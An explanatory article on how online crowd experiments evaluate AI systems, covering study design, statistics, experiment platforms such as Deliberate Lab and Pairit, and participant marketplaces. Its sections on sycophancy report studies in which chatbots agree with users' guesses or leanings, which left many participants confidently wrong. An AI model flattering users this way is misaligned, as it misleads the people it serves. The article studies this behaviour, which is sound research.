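# Online crowd experiments for evaluating AI systems: how they work and what they can show

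## What are online crowd experiments on AI systems?

Online crowd experiments on AI systems are studies in which researchers recruit many people over the internet and measure how they judge an AI model, talk to it, work with it, or perform the same tasks it does. Most current studies concern large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots. Participants use their own computers, often for only a few minutes, and many earn a dollar or two.

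The method comes from psychology and experimental economics. Unlike a benchmark, it can measure what people do after reading a model's answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that a program gives to a model and usually scores automatically, so its score describes only the answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, states that researchers have to assign people to conditions and compare the groups to learn how access to a model affects people.

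### One experiment from start to finish

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked whether a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its user, keeps the user from finding the truth. They recruited 557 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants, and paid each of them $1.10 for a task that took a median of 5.4 minutes. The task was a guessing game adapted from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, typed a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot supplied the sequence in the second and third rounds.

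Each participant used one of five chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. The main comparison is between the default chatbot, which had no special instructions about which sequences to offer, and one that took its sequences from a prepared list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed. In the default group, 5.9% of participants ended on the right rule, compared with 29.5% in the random-list group. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points in the default group and fell by 56.8 points in the random-list group.

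Batista and Griffiths had derived the pattern beforehand. In their derivation, an ideal reasoner sees some first data d₀ and gives each hypothesis h the probability p(h | d₀). The reasoner tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, drawn from those probabilities, and the chatbot answers with a new example drawn from h* instead of from the world. Averaged over many such reasoners, the new examples follow exactly the distribution that the reasoners already expected, so the average belief stays at p(h | d₀) and the population learns nothing. Each individual, however, keeps seeing examples that fit h* and becomes more confident in it.

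### How to read the design and the numbers

Random assignment means chance decides which condition a participant enters. With roughly 110 people per chatbot, differences in age, patience or skill at puzzles tend to even out between the groups, so the chatbot is the likely cause of the gap. If participants had picked their own chatbot, keen AI users might have gathered in one group and caused the gap themselves.

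The game had a between-subject design, meaning that each person used only one chatbot. Repeating it with a second chatbot would have made little sense, because nobody can discover the same rule twice. In a within-subject design, each person goes through several conditions, and researchers compare that person's results across them. This removes much of the noise from differences between people, but the first condition may affect how people respond to the second. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study with students at one university, had each participant improve machine-learning models with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) combined both designs. Each of its 158 participants received one of three styles of chatbot feedback, but all of them went through the same two scenarios, and the researchers varied the order so that it would not favour either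 scenario.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before the data come in, which guards against trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Batista and Griffiths preregistered the prediction that the default chatbot would do worse than one instructed to contradict the participant's guess. It did, by 5.9% to 14.1%. The p-value was .043, meaning that if there were no real difference between the two chatbots, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would turn up about 4 times in 100. The far larger gap between the default chatbot and the random list was exploratory, because it was not among the preregistered hypotheses. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of p < .005 for treating a new causal claim about AI as established. By that standard, the preregistered result is only suggestive. The larger exploratory gap still needs a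 study that predicts it in advance. Batista and Griffiths also disclosed that they had departed from their plan by recovering partial data from people who had not finished, changing a statistical test, and using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to mark the guesses.

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average. The change in confidence differed by 62 points between the default and random-list groups, and the standard deviation was about 32 points, so the effect was 1.92 standard deviations. Few effects of AI models on people are nearly that large. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers without better information to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

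A confidence interval shows how precisely a study estimates an effect. Researchers compute a 95% interval with a method that would include the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. The random list and the default chatbot differed by 23.6 percentage points, with an interval from 13.2 to 34.0, so the difference is real but its size is uncertain. Another pair of chatbots, one told to confirm guesses and one told to contradict them, differed by 5.7 points in favour of contradiction. That interval runs from 14.5 points in favour of contradiction to 2.9 points in favour of confirmation, so the data are compatible with no difference.

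A study's results are valid if they mean what the researchers take them to mean. Internal validity is the degree to which the condition alone produced the difference between groups. A study loses it if, for example, the company behind a model updates it halfway through, or if people in the group without AI secretly use a chatbot. Uneven dropout is another threat. In the guessing game, 16.1% of participants in the random-list group never gave a final confidence rating, against 1.8% in the group whose chatbot confirmed their guesses, perhaps because confused participants left. If the same 16.1% were missing from the discovery figures and all of them would have failed, the random-list group's discovery rate would drop from 29.5% to about 25%, still far above the default chatbot's 5.9%. The confidence figures are harder to defend, because nobody knows how the missing people would have rated themselves.

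Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is meant to measure. If the measure is badly chosen, even a flawless experiment gives what *Principles and Guidelines* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". A study that scores "writing quality" by counting words will rate a chatbot's writing as better when it is only longer. The guessing game counted "even numbers that go up by two" as wrong, and used success at one number puzzle as a measure of progress towards the truth in general.

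External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, models and settings. For example, the effect of one version of GPT on players of a number game may not hold for another model or for a decision about savings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a much broader range of decisions, with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks that ranged from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants first stated which way they leaned, then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one prompted to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet a chat with it moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on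 tasks with a correct answer by 0.12. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths compared chatbots only with one another, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no conversation. An agreeable chatbot can be a worse source of evidence than an unbiased sample and still be more informative than nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that extra sycophancy weakened the moderating effect, which fits the concern behind the guessing game.

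### What participants do

Participants in both studies worked with a model, which is one of four roles that researchers give participants. The role strongly affects what a study can measure.

In the least demanding task, participants judge model answers, either by rating one or by picking the better of two. This measures preference, which can differ from accuracy when participants can't check the facts. It is unsettled how much flattery improves ratings. Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, so people may like some validation but tire of more.

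Participants can also try to tell a model's words from a person's. This task is called the Turing test, after the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators chatted with a person and a model at the same time for up to five minutes. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) instead collected single judgements from 1,904 people for GPT-4 and 1,920 for GPT-5, on answers written in advance. Such studies measure how well a model passes for human with particular judges and time limits, so a model can score higher because the judges are poor or because its imitation is better.

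When people and models attempt the same task, the people's results serve as a human baseline that researchers compare with the model's score. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gives language models a version of Wason's original puzzle, in which people proposed sequences of three numbers to work out a hidden rule, which was any three increasing numbers. In Wason's experiment, 6 of 29 people were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 of 29 found it within 45 minutes. The human baseline is therefore 21% if only the first announcement counts, or 72% if later ones count too, and a model that solved half the puzzles would score above the first figure but below the second.

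Working with the model is the participant role closest to ordinary use, and it shows what a person achieves with help. An experiment needs a further step to show whether any benefit remains once the help is gone. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) recruited 614 people, who answered mathematics problems and, except for the control group, discussed each one with AI agents in a five-minute lesson. Everyone then played Tetris for a minute as a distraction and solved variants of the same problems alone. Only this last test counted as the main result, because participants may answer well during a lesson just by copying the agent.

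### Marketplaces, experiment platforms and voting sites

Three kinds of online service make these studies possible. Recruitment marketplaces supply the participants. Researchers post a study with its pay and entry conditions, and members who qualify can take part. Prolific's *Get authentic data for your research in hours, not weeks* advertises more than 300,000 active participants and over 300 filters. Filters can greatly shrink the pool. *EduWild* (2026), a study of educational chatbots, required participants to be currently enrolled at a US college. On Prolific, 9,242 people qualified, and the study recruited 200 of them.

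An experiment platform is the software that participants use once they have signed up. It presents the tasks, assigns the conditions and records the data, and it has to keep everything except the condition the same. *EduWild* randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of a chatbot. Both versions used the same scenario cards and chat window, so only the way they generated replies differed. Qualtrics, a survey tool, is enough for many studies with one participant at a time, and Batista and Griffiths built their chatbot game into it. Live sessions that mix several people with AI models need more specialised software, such as Pairit or the system described in *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025).

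A web link usually connects the marketplace to the platform. In *LIONESS Lab*, Giamattei, Yahosseini and colleagues (2020) describe how this works on their own platform. A participant accepts the job on the marketplace and follows the link to the experiment, which runs as a separate program and blocks anyone who tries to enter twice. At the end, the participant returns to the marketplace. Because the marketplace and experiment are separate, researchers can often recruit participants elsewhere while keeping the same experiment.

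Visitors to voting sites such as Arena both ask the questions and judge the answers, voting for the better of two responses from unnamed models. The site chooses the two models, but researchers don't choose the visitors or their questions. The results therefore describe the preferences of the people who happened to visit, on the questions they asked.

### From Mechanical Turk to experiments with LLMs

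Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs that computers did badly, such as naming the sentiment of a sentence. It was named after an 18th-century chess machine that supposedly ran by itself but had a human operator (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk service now on life support*, 2026). Amazon sold the service as "human intelligence through an API", meaning that a program could order human work as it would order a calculation. Psychologists and economists later took it up as a cheap source of participants. In 2020, Giamattei and colleagues cited a decade of comparisons in which data from online experiments generally matched laboratory data in quality, though there was some dissent.

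Software tools for running these experiments followed. *psiTurk*, an open-source framework, worked mainly with Mechanical Turk and aimed to make experiments easier to build and share. The jsPsych library let researchers build psychological tasks that run in a web browser, and oTree did the same for the interactive games used in experimental economics, where one player's payment depends on another's choice.

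Prolific opened in 2014 as a platform for research. It grew out of a student project, according to Grove in *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research*. Prolific says it found its first participants through social media, flyers on university campuses and a referral scheme. Meanwhile, Mechanical Turk's reputation suffered. In the blog post *Mechanical Turk*, Gureckis (2021), one of psiTurk's developers, describes a "bot panic" among researchers in the summer of 2018 and newer complaints about declining data quality. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026 and closed the service on 30 September. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that the company gave no specific reason. Competitors such as CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) are now trying to attract the researchers who relied on it, but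 much of the older literature is based on a participant pool that researchers can no longer sample.

LLMs first appeared in these experiments as objects of study and soon took on other roles. In *Beyond pass or fail*, GPT-4 and GPT-5 wrote answers for people to judge and also acted as judges themselves. Models also do some of the measuring. One graded the guesses in Batista and Griffiths' game. Conlon and Schwardmann had LLMs rate thousands of conversation transcripts for sycophancy and found that the ratings correlated strongly with human assistants' judgments.

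## How is a live experiment with people and AI models run?

In a live experiment, unlike a survey that people can answer whenever they like, several people and often one or more AI models have to be in the same session at the same time. The software has to gather people who arrive minutes apart, sort them into groups, keep them there and pass messages between them. Deliberate Lab, a free open-source platform, does this without requiring the experimenter to write code. Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in October 2025.

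In one of the largest studies on Deliberate Lab, a psychology lab studied how gender affects whom a group elects as its leader. The lab recruited 1,000 people and divided them into 250 groups of four. No AI model took part, so the study shows how the software handles the simpler case of an experiment with only people.

### From configuration to data file

An experiment on Deliberate Lab is a series of stages, such as a consent form, a survey, a quiz on the instructions, a group chat, an election or a payout. Researchers pick stages from a menu, put them in order and fill in the text, questions and timers. They can also start from a template or a copy of an earlier experiment. They can edit the stages only until the first participant joins, which keeps the sequence the same for everyone.

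The psychology lab adapted "Lost at Sea", a group exercise from 1975 in which people rank safety items after an imaginary shipwreck. Each group chatted and then elected a leader, who answered multiple-choice questions on the task. The group's pay depended on the leader's answers, so a group that passed over its best candidate because of gender could lose money. Profiles showed each member's gender in half of the groups and hid it behind animal pseudonyms in the other half.

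Every group had to have two men and two people who were not men, but people don't arrive online in groups like that, so the lab used a lobby. Participants in a lobby study wait in a shared area, where they can read the instructions and take the quiz at their own pace. Deliberate Lab then transfers them into cohorts, its name for groups that go through the experiment together and share a chat and a vote. It can sort people by arrival time or by their survey answers, and it removes anyone it can't match within a time limit. A lobby can also keep dropouts from biasing the comparison between conditions. If researchers assign the condition only once a group has formed, people who get tired of waiting leave before the condition can affect them.

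Participants are paid at the end, and a completion code confirms that those from Prolific have finished. The researcher can download a spreadsheet that lists each participant's completion status and bonus. A separate archive contains the experiment's configuration, chat transcripts, survey answers and logs. Researchers have to save the archive in time, because the public version of Deliberate Lab deletes experiment data after six months.

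The 1,000 participants produced only 250 elections, or 125 per condition, so the sample size for the question of who wins is 250. An analysis of individual votes would have more data points, but it would have to account for group members having just talked to each other. Qian and colleagues don't report who won the elections. They present the study as an example of what the platform can handle, and one of the psychologists told them that programming the study on another platform would have taken at least two to three months.

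### Adding a model to the conversation

Researchers can add a model to a Deliberate Lab experiment as a mediator or as a participant. A mediator takes part in a single stage, for example as a facilitator in a group chat or a private coach for one participant. An AI participant has a persona and goes through the whole experiment as a person would, including the surveys and votes. For both roles, researchers write the instructions, choose which earlier answers the model can see, and supply an access key for the model.

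An ordinary chatbot answers every message it receives, which works badly in a group, where many messages are meant for someone else. Early models on Deliberate Lab replied to nearly everything, which made their interventions less effective. Each new message still triggers a call to the model, but the developers added a "shouldRespond" field to the model's output that determines whether its reply appears in the chat. Researchers can add their own fields. For example, a safety moderator could rate the severity of each message from 1 to 5 and speak only above a certain score. Models also tended to react to old messages and miss recent ones, so the transcript they receive now includes the speaker and time of each message.

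Speed is another difficulty, because a person who types 40 words per minute needs a minute for a 40-word message, while a model may need a few seconds. When several models tried to speak at once, Deliberate Lab originally picked one at random, but faster models still dominated the conversation. The developers therefore added an artificial typing delay, which researchers set in words per minute. At a setting of *w*, a message of *n* words takes 60*n*/*w* seconds. When several models try to speak at once, those with faster settings now speak more often. If a study compares two models and the faster typist has more influence, the reason may be that it speaks more often.

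*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) cites evidence that even modest delays in replies frustrate participants and can make certain kinds of people more likely to quit. Simple Chat therefore displays each reply while the model is still producing it, whereas Deliberate Lab adds a typing delay. The right choice depends on the model's role. People expect a chatbot to answer at once, but a model acting as a member of a group has to give the others time to type.

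Names can influence models too. On Deliberate Lab, pseudonyms such as "Anonymous Bear" sometimes led models to make puns or add emojis, so models are now instructed by default to ignore the name's meaning. Such reactions can distort the results when pseudonyms are part of the experiment. If the election study had included a model, it might have joked only in the groups with animal names, and the two conditions would then have differed in more than whether gender was visible.

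Models on Deliberate Lab speak only in response to what others write. In *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a configurable platform that can also prompt a model at regular intervals. They tested this with a hiring task in which one person and two models, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose among three pilots. The best candidate's strengths were spread across the three members' files, so the group could recognise them only by sharing what each member knew. The models either responded only after the person wrote something (the passive condition) or were prompted every 30 seconds to decide whether to speak (the proactive condition). People wrote more messages with proactive models, an average of 13.1 compared with 10.75 with passive ones, but the messages were shorter.

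Yao and colleagues also report accuracy of 16.7% with proactive models and 8.3% with passive ones. Only 16 people took part, eight in each condition. With three votes per group, those percentages would correspond to four and two correct votes out of 24, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that the platform can vary a model's initiative, but it is too small to establish whether initiative helps.

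The same platform is designed to give models and people equal access to the experiment. At set intervals, a model receives a summary of what a participant in its position could see, and it can take only the actions that the rules allow. If it attempts anything else, the software returns an error and prompts it for another response. Without these limits, a model could do well in a trading game only because it saw everyone's private stock.

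The same information can affect people and AI models differently. Yao and colleagues had 16 people play a trading game, each with five GPT-4o agents, and removed a panel that showed what the other players were doing. The agents' average wealth in the game fell from $254.0 to $218.1, while the people's stayed at about $375. Perhaps people can keep track of a market without the panel and these agents couldn't, but the sample is too small to say much about people or models in general.

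### Keeping a group together

One person who quits a live group experiment can spoil the data of everyone else in the group, whereas quitting an ordinary survey affects only that person's answers. If each person leaves independently with probability *p*, a group of *n* stays complete with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About 81% of four-person groups stay complete when each person has a 5% chance of leaving, and about 66% do when the chance is 10%.

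During a session, Deliberate Lab shows researchers who is connected, who is inactive and who has fallen behind. Researchers can send an attention check, which asks a participant to confirm that they are still there. If someone doesn't respond, researchers can remove and replace them during the session. In the platform's first twelve months, experimenters sent 527 attention checks, and participants passed 395 of them (75%). Experimenters also removed 393 participants. They can send checks specifically to people who already seem inactive, so the 25% failure rate isn't an estimate of how many online participants stop paying attention.

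Researchers can message participants, enter answers for them and change a model's instructions while the study is running, but these interventions can distort the results. If researchers help struggling groups more often in one condition than in another, the measured difference between the conditions will include the effect of that help. A replacement who joins halfway through will also have missed the earlier discussion. Researchers can limit these problems by deciding in advance when to intervene and following the same rules in every condition. They should treat any change to the model's instructions after the study has started as a change of condition.

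Leaving incomplete groups out of the analysis can bias the results, because dropout can differ between conditions, as it did in Batista and Griffiths' guessing game. If the people who most dislike an AI mediator quit, the remaining groups' ratings will make it look better than it was. Researchers therefore need to report how many groups each condition lost.

### What a year of use looked like

Qian and colleagues opened a public version of Deliberate Lab in October 2024 and recorded twelve months of its use. They counted 597 experiments, 9,195 participant entries and 88 experimenter accounts, some of which apparently belonged to whole teams. Most of the experiments were pilots with fewer than 100 participants, and a few large studies caused spikes in participant entries.

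Researchers create far more experiments than they run as studies. Detailed records exist only for the last six months, when 38 experimenters created 222 active experiments. Only 57 of these had any participants. The other 165 (74%) had none, probably because researchers were still testing the setup. Sixty of the 222 included a template for an AI mediator and 28 included one for an AI participant, but the figures don't include how many of those models interacted with a person.

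Qian and colleagues also interviewed five users. A psychology student with little coding experience, who had worked on the election study, gave Deliberate Lab 5 out of 5 for ease of use. Two engineers with a lot of coding experience gave it 2 and 1. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but the scores suggest that a tool that requires no code can still be hard for some people to use. Several users wanted to launch batches of experiments that differ in one setting, such as the payment, or to send participants down different paths depending on their earlier answers. The platform supports only text conversations, so researchers can't use it to study voice assistants or video meetings.

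### The whole protocol in one file

Pairit puts the design of an experiment into a single text file. Ju and Aral (2026) describe the experiment as a graph, with pages as points and the possible moves between them as arrows. The file lists every page and move, the rules for random assignment and for matching participants, and the AI models with their instructions. Before the study starts, the software checks the file for mistakes, such as a button that leads to a nonexistent page.

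The researcher also writes a rule in advance for when a group fails to form, so nobody has to decide during the session what to do with people left waiting. A waiting participant goes to the discussion page if a partner arrives in time. Otherwise, the participant can go to a solo task or a final survey and still receive full pay.

Besides talking, models on Pairit can edit a document they share with participants, change a value the experiment is tracking, or end a discussion once the group has agreed. The researcher decides whether a model becomes active when it enters the room, after every message or after every few messages. Pairit records changes to shared documents keystroke by keystroke, so researchers can find out who wrote which part of a text, which a chat transcript alone wouldn't show. The logs also contain the model's name, settings, instructions and unedited output.

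The evidence that the system works at scale comes mainly from the developers' own studies. In one, 2,234 people from Prolific made advertisements, each paired with either another person or an AI model. In another, 2,500 people negotiated in pairs while researchers tested different kinds of AI assistance. The advertising study ran on an earlier version of the software, and Ju and Aral don't claim that the current file format could run it without changes. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the basic functions, such as live matching and shared editing, than for the new format.

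Ju and Aral co-founded Pairium, which develops and maintains Pairit, so they have a commercial interest in its success. Anyone can inspect the code, but researchers run studies through the company's hosted service, which is only now opening to outside laboratories in a test version. Other laboratories could repeat a study by reusing its published file, but they would still need access to the same model.

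### How the platforms compare

Researchers arrange the steps of a study on a visual canvas in Epitome, a platform developed by researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities. In *Epitome*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe chatbots, chat rooms that mix people with several models, and simulated towns populated only by models. They call it the world's first open platform for deeply integrating AI and social science, but researchers have to ask them for access while it is in testing. In small trials, they repeated one study with 46 managers, 35 of whom they included in the analysis, and another with 31 writers.

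Older platforms can also run live groups, but they weren't designed around LLMs. oTree and Empirica both require programming, and researchers have to add any AI participants themselves. oTree users can install an extension that connects it to OpenAI's GPT models. According to Bermudez Schettino and colleagues, a test version of oTree 6.0 can contact outside services such as LLMs, but it doesn't provide a chat window. LIONESS Lab, a platform from Giamattei and colleagues, forms groups as people arrive and has built-in features for handling dropouts. It works well for games between people, but it dates from before ChatGPT.

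| Platform | How researchers set up a study | What AI models can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate Lab | Choose stages on screen | Chat, mediate, answer surveys and vote | Text only, with few options for branching |
| Pairit | Write one text file | Chat, edit shared documents and end discussions | Runs on the developers' service, still in testing |
| Epitome | Arrange steps on a canvas | Chat with people or other models | Access on request, with small trials so far |
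| Platform by Yao and colleagues | Choose settings on screen or write a configuration file | Chat, trade and vote under the same limits as people | Only 16 participants in each trial |
| oTree | Write code | Chat through extensions | Requires programming |
| Empirica | Write code | Nothing without custom programming | Requires programming |
| LIONESS Lab | Use a web-based editor | Nothing without custom work | Predates LLM chatbots |

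The developers' own comparisons need some caution, because Qu and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Ju and Aral each published a table of features in which their own platform does best. The tables also go out of date. Yao and colleagues, citing work from 2025, describe Pairit as an environment for one fixed kind of task, but Ju and Aral's 2026 version lets researchers define their own tasks. Nor do the tables show how a platform performs with real participants, such as how many groups finish or how long people wait for a reply.

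Researchers don't need a live platform for many studies. One user Qian and colleagues interviewed, an AI safety researcher, was still using ordinary survey tools because the study didn't require people and models to interact directly.

### An embedded model or a public chatbot?

The simplest way to include a chatbot is to send participants to a public one, such as ChatGPT, and ask them to come back afterwards. This requires no programming, but Bermudez Schettino and colleagues warn that it gives researchers little control over the conversation. Researchers can't set the chatbot's underlying instructions or ensure that everyone gets the same version and features. Unless participants share their conversations, researchers also don't know what participants asked or whether they used the chatbot at all.

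Researchers can embed a model in the study. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues built Simple Chat, which places a chat window inside a survey on Qualtrics, oTree or a similar tool. The window's web address contains a participant code and the model's name, so researchers can match each conversation to the right survey answers and assign different models to different conditions.

Costello and colleagues (2024) used this control in an experiment on conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed in and their reasons for believing it. The software inserted these details into the instructions for GPT-4 Turbo. With a public chatbot, the researchers would have had to rely on participants to enter the right instructions. The model then tried to change the participant's mind over three rounds of conversation, while people in the control group talked to the same model about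 an unrelated topic. Because both groups talked to the model, the comparison separates the effect of its arguments from the effect of simply chatting with an AI.

Embedding also records what people did. Qu and colleagues repeated *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a study of professional writing tasks in which some participants could use ChatGPT. Epitome recorded the number and content of participants' requests to the model, which the original study hadn't captured. People who made fewer and more specific requests did better. This doesn't show that making fewer requests improves the work, because people who found the task difficult may have asked for more help.

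An embedded model also has drawbacks. Participants can open the chat window's address outside the survey, which can corrupt the data. The model may also behave differently from the everyday product, which includes the company's instructions and may search the web or remember earlier conversations. A study of how ChatGPT affects its users may therefore need ChatGPT itself, even though researchers have less control over it. An embedded model is the better choice when researchers want to know which part of a conversation causes an effect.

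## Who takes part, and does it change the result?

Participants in online experiments are rarely a random sample of any population. They joined a marketplace, met a study's entry conditions and chose it from a list, often because of the pay. Random assignment keeps the comparison between conditions fair, but people outside the sample may react differently. Who takes part matters even more when researchers want to estimate an average for a population, such as the share of people who prefer one model to another.

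### How researchers find, screen and pay participants

*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crowdsourcing sites from panels. On a crowdsourcing site such as Prolific, people choose their own studies. A panel company approaches people who have already signed up for surveys, decides what they earn, and may draw on several suppliers for one study. Qualtrics, which sells panel samples as well as survey software, doesn't tell researchers which suppliers it used, according to *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023). Qualtrics rewards participants with cash, gift cards, air miles or food coupons. Many universities also have pools of students who take part for course credit.

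Researchers screen people by their profile or by their record. A common record-based filter is the approval rate, the share of a person's past work that clients accepted. The filter is weak because academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes, so careless participants can keep a high rate. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested it on Mechanical Turk in 2024. Workers with an approval rate of at least 95% missed many attention checks, as did workers recruited without any filter. "Master" workers, whom Amazon selected for their performance, almost never missed one. Yet only one of the 110 psychology papers from 2024 that Shimoni and Axelrod examined required master status.

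Participants' profiles can also be false. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* describes a researcher who recruited a special population and concluded that participants had lied either to the platform or to her. Researchers can reduce this risk by repeating the screening question during the study, without revealing which answer qualifies.

Researchers can also test a skill directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments with 76,977 UK adults from Prolific, gave participants a short writing test before random assignment and excluded anyone who failed. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and there was some evidence that dropout differed between conditions.

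Volunteers on public websites, such as the self-selected voters on Arena, take part without pay because they are curious or want to use the service. They have no financial reason to rush or to lie about who they are, but researchers can't easily fill quotas with them and may not know their age or country. Volunteer data can still be sound. Cohen and colleagues cite several large studies of unpaid participants in which age differences on vocabulary, memory and attention tests matched established norms.

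### How the marketplaces compare

Douglas and colleagues gave the same survey to about 500 people from each of five sources. They counted a respondent as high-quality if that person passed at least four of five attention checks and met several other conditions, such as spending at least three minutes on the survey and having a location no other participant shared.

| Source | High-quality respondents | Cost per high-quality respondent | Median surveys in the past week | Average age |
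|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 67.9% | $1.90 | 13.5 | 37 |
| CloudResearch's filtered access to Mechanical Turk | 62.0% | $2.00 | 40 | 42 |
| Qualtrics | 53.2% | $8.17 | 5 | 64 |
| University students | 52.8% | $0 | 2 | 19 |
| Mechanical Turk | 26.4% | $4.36 | 15 | 39 |

The figure for Mechanical Turk may make the platform look somewhat worse than it is, because two honest people can share a location, and only 53.4% of its participants had a unique one. But it also came last on other measures. In one test, participants watched one of three short videos and later had to pick its description. On Mechanical Turk, 52.2% chose correctly, compared with 83.5% on Prolific.

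Douglas and colleagues took no money from the companies they compared, which matters because some earlier evidence came from the companies themselves. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, a team that included Prolific's chief executive, reported in *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research* that only Prolific provided high quality on every measure. CloudResearch objected that the team had switched off many of its quality filters. In a second study with filters on, CloudResearch's data were also good.

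The choice of where to recruit participants affects how representative the sample is, as well as the quality of the answers. In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Stagnaro and colleagues compared nine sources with 13,053 participants in total. Samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, but their participants were often less attentive or honest. Participants from Prolific and CloudResearch gave better answers but were less typical of the population, and Mechanical Turk did badly on both measures. Two attention checks near the start improved the answers without making the samples less representative.

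By 2026 the gap in quality had grown large. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran one survey with about 50 people on each marketplace. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together, and the researchers flagged 83.7% for using an LLM. On Prolific the figures were 0% and 8%.

A poor pool can still contain good participants. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) repeated a video-rating test five times on each marketplace, using only workers already vetted on Mechanical Turk. The average scores for each clip had a correlation of 0.94 between the marketplaces, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The main difference was that people on Prolific gave lower scores to videos that froze. For a simple perceptual task, vetting can matter more than the marketplace.

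Because Mechanical Turk has closed, these comparisons are mainly useful for judging older studies. Other marketplaces also change. Cohen and colleagues recount that in July 2021 a blogger recommended Prolific as a way to make money, and her audience of mostly young women skewed its participant pool. When a study recruited its participants can therefore matter as much as which marketplace it used.

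### Practised participants

Many participants take surveys often. In Douglas and colleagues' sample, the median CloudResearch participant reported taking 800 surveys in the past year, and the median Prolific participant reported 170. The sample excluded beginners, because participants from both platforms needed at least 100 completed surveys to take part, a common requirement.

Experience helps people follow instructions, but it can spoil tasks that depend on surprise. For example, a participant who already knew Wason's puzzle might have found the answer in Batista and Griffiths' guessing game whatever the chatbot did. Shimoni and Axelrod therefore recommend master workers mainly for studies that don't need naive participants.

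The same questionnaire can also measure different things in different groups. *Data from students and crowdsourced online platforms do not often measure the same thing* (Logan, 2023) discusses research by Alley, Axt and Flake, which found that psychological scales often don't capture the same trait in student and crowdsourced samples. If students and Prolific members understand "trust in AI" differently, a gap between their average scores may be weak evidence of which group trusts AI more.

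### PRISM: recording who gave each rating

Developers use people's ratings to train models as well as to compare them, so the choice of raters can influence how a model behaves. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and linked every rating to a profile of the rater, so other researchers can recalculate the results for particular groups.

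Participants first described their background, their values and what they wanted from an AI model. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

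People largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should be aligned with their values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Kirk and colleagues matched their UK and US samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some differences remained. For other countries, they ran 33 separate country studies so that those with many Prolific members wouldn't dominate. But all participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. An English-speaking Prolific member is unlikely to be typical of a country where few people speak English.

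### HUMAINE: rankings for different groups

PRISM covers many countries with few people in each. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) instead concentrates on the UK and the US. The project, HUMAINE, ranked 28 models using judgements from 23,404 Prolific participants. All three researchers work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that carefully selected participants matter.

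The researchers recruited for 22 strata, or groups, each with its own recruitment target. Six were age groups (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over in each of the two countries), eight were ethnic groups and eight were political groups. One person could belong to several strata and take part once for each.

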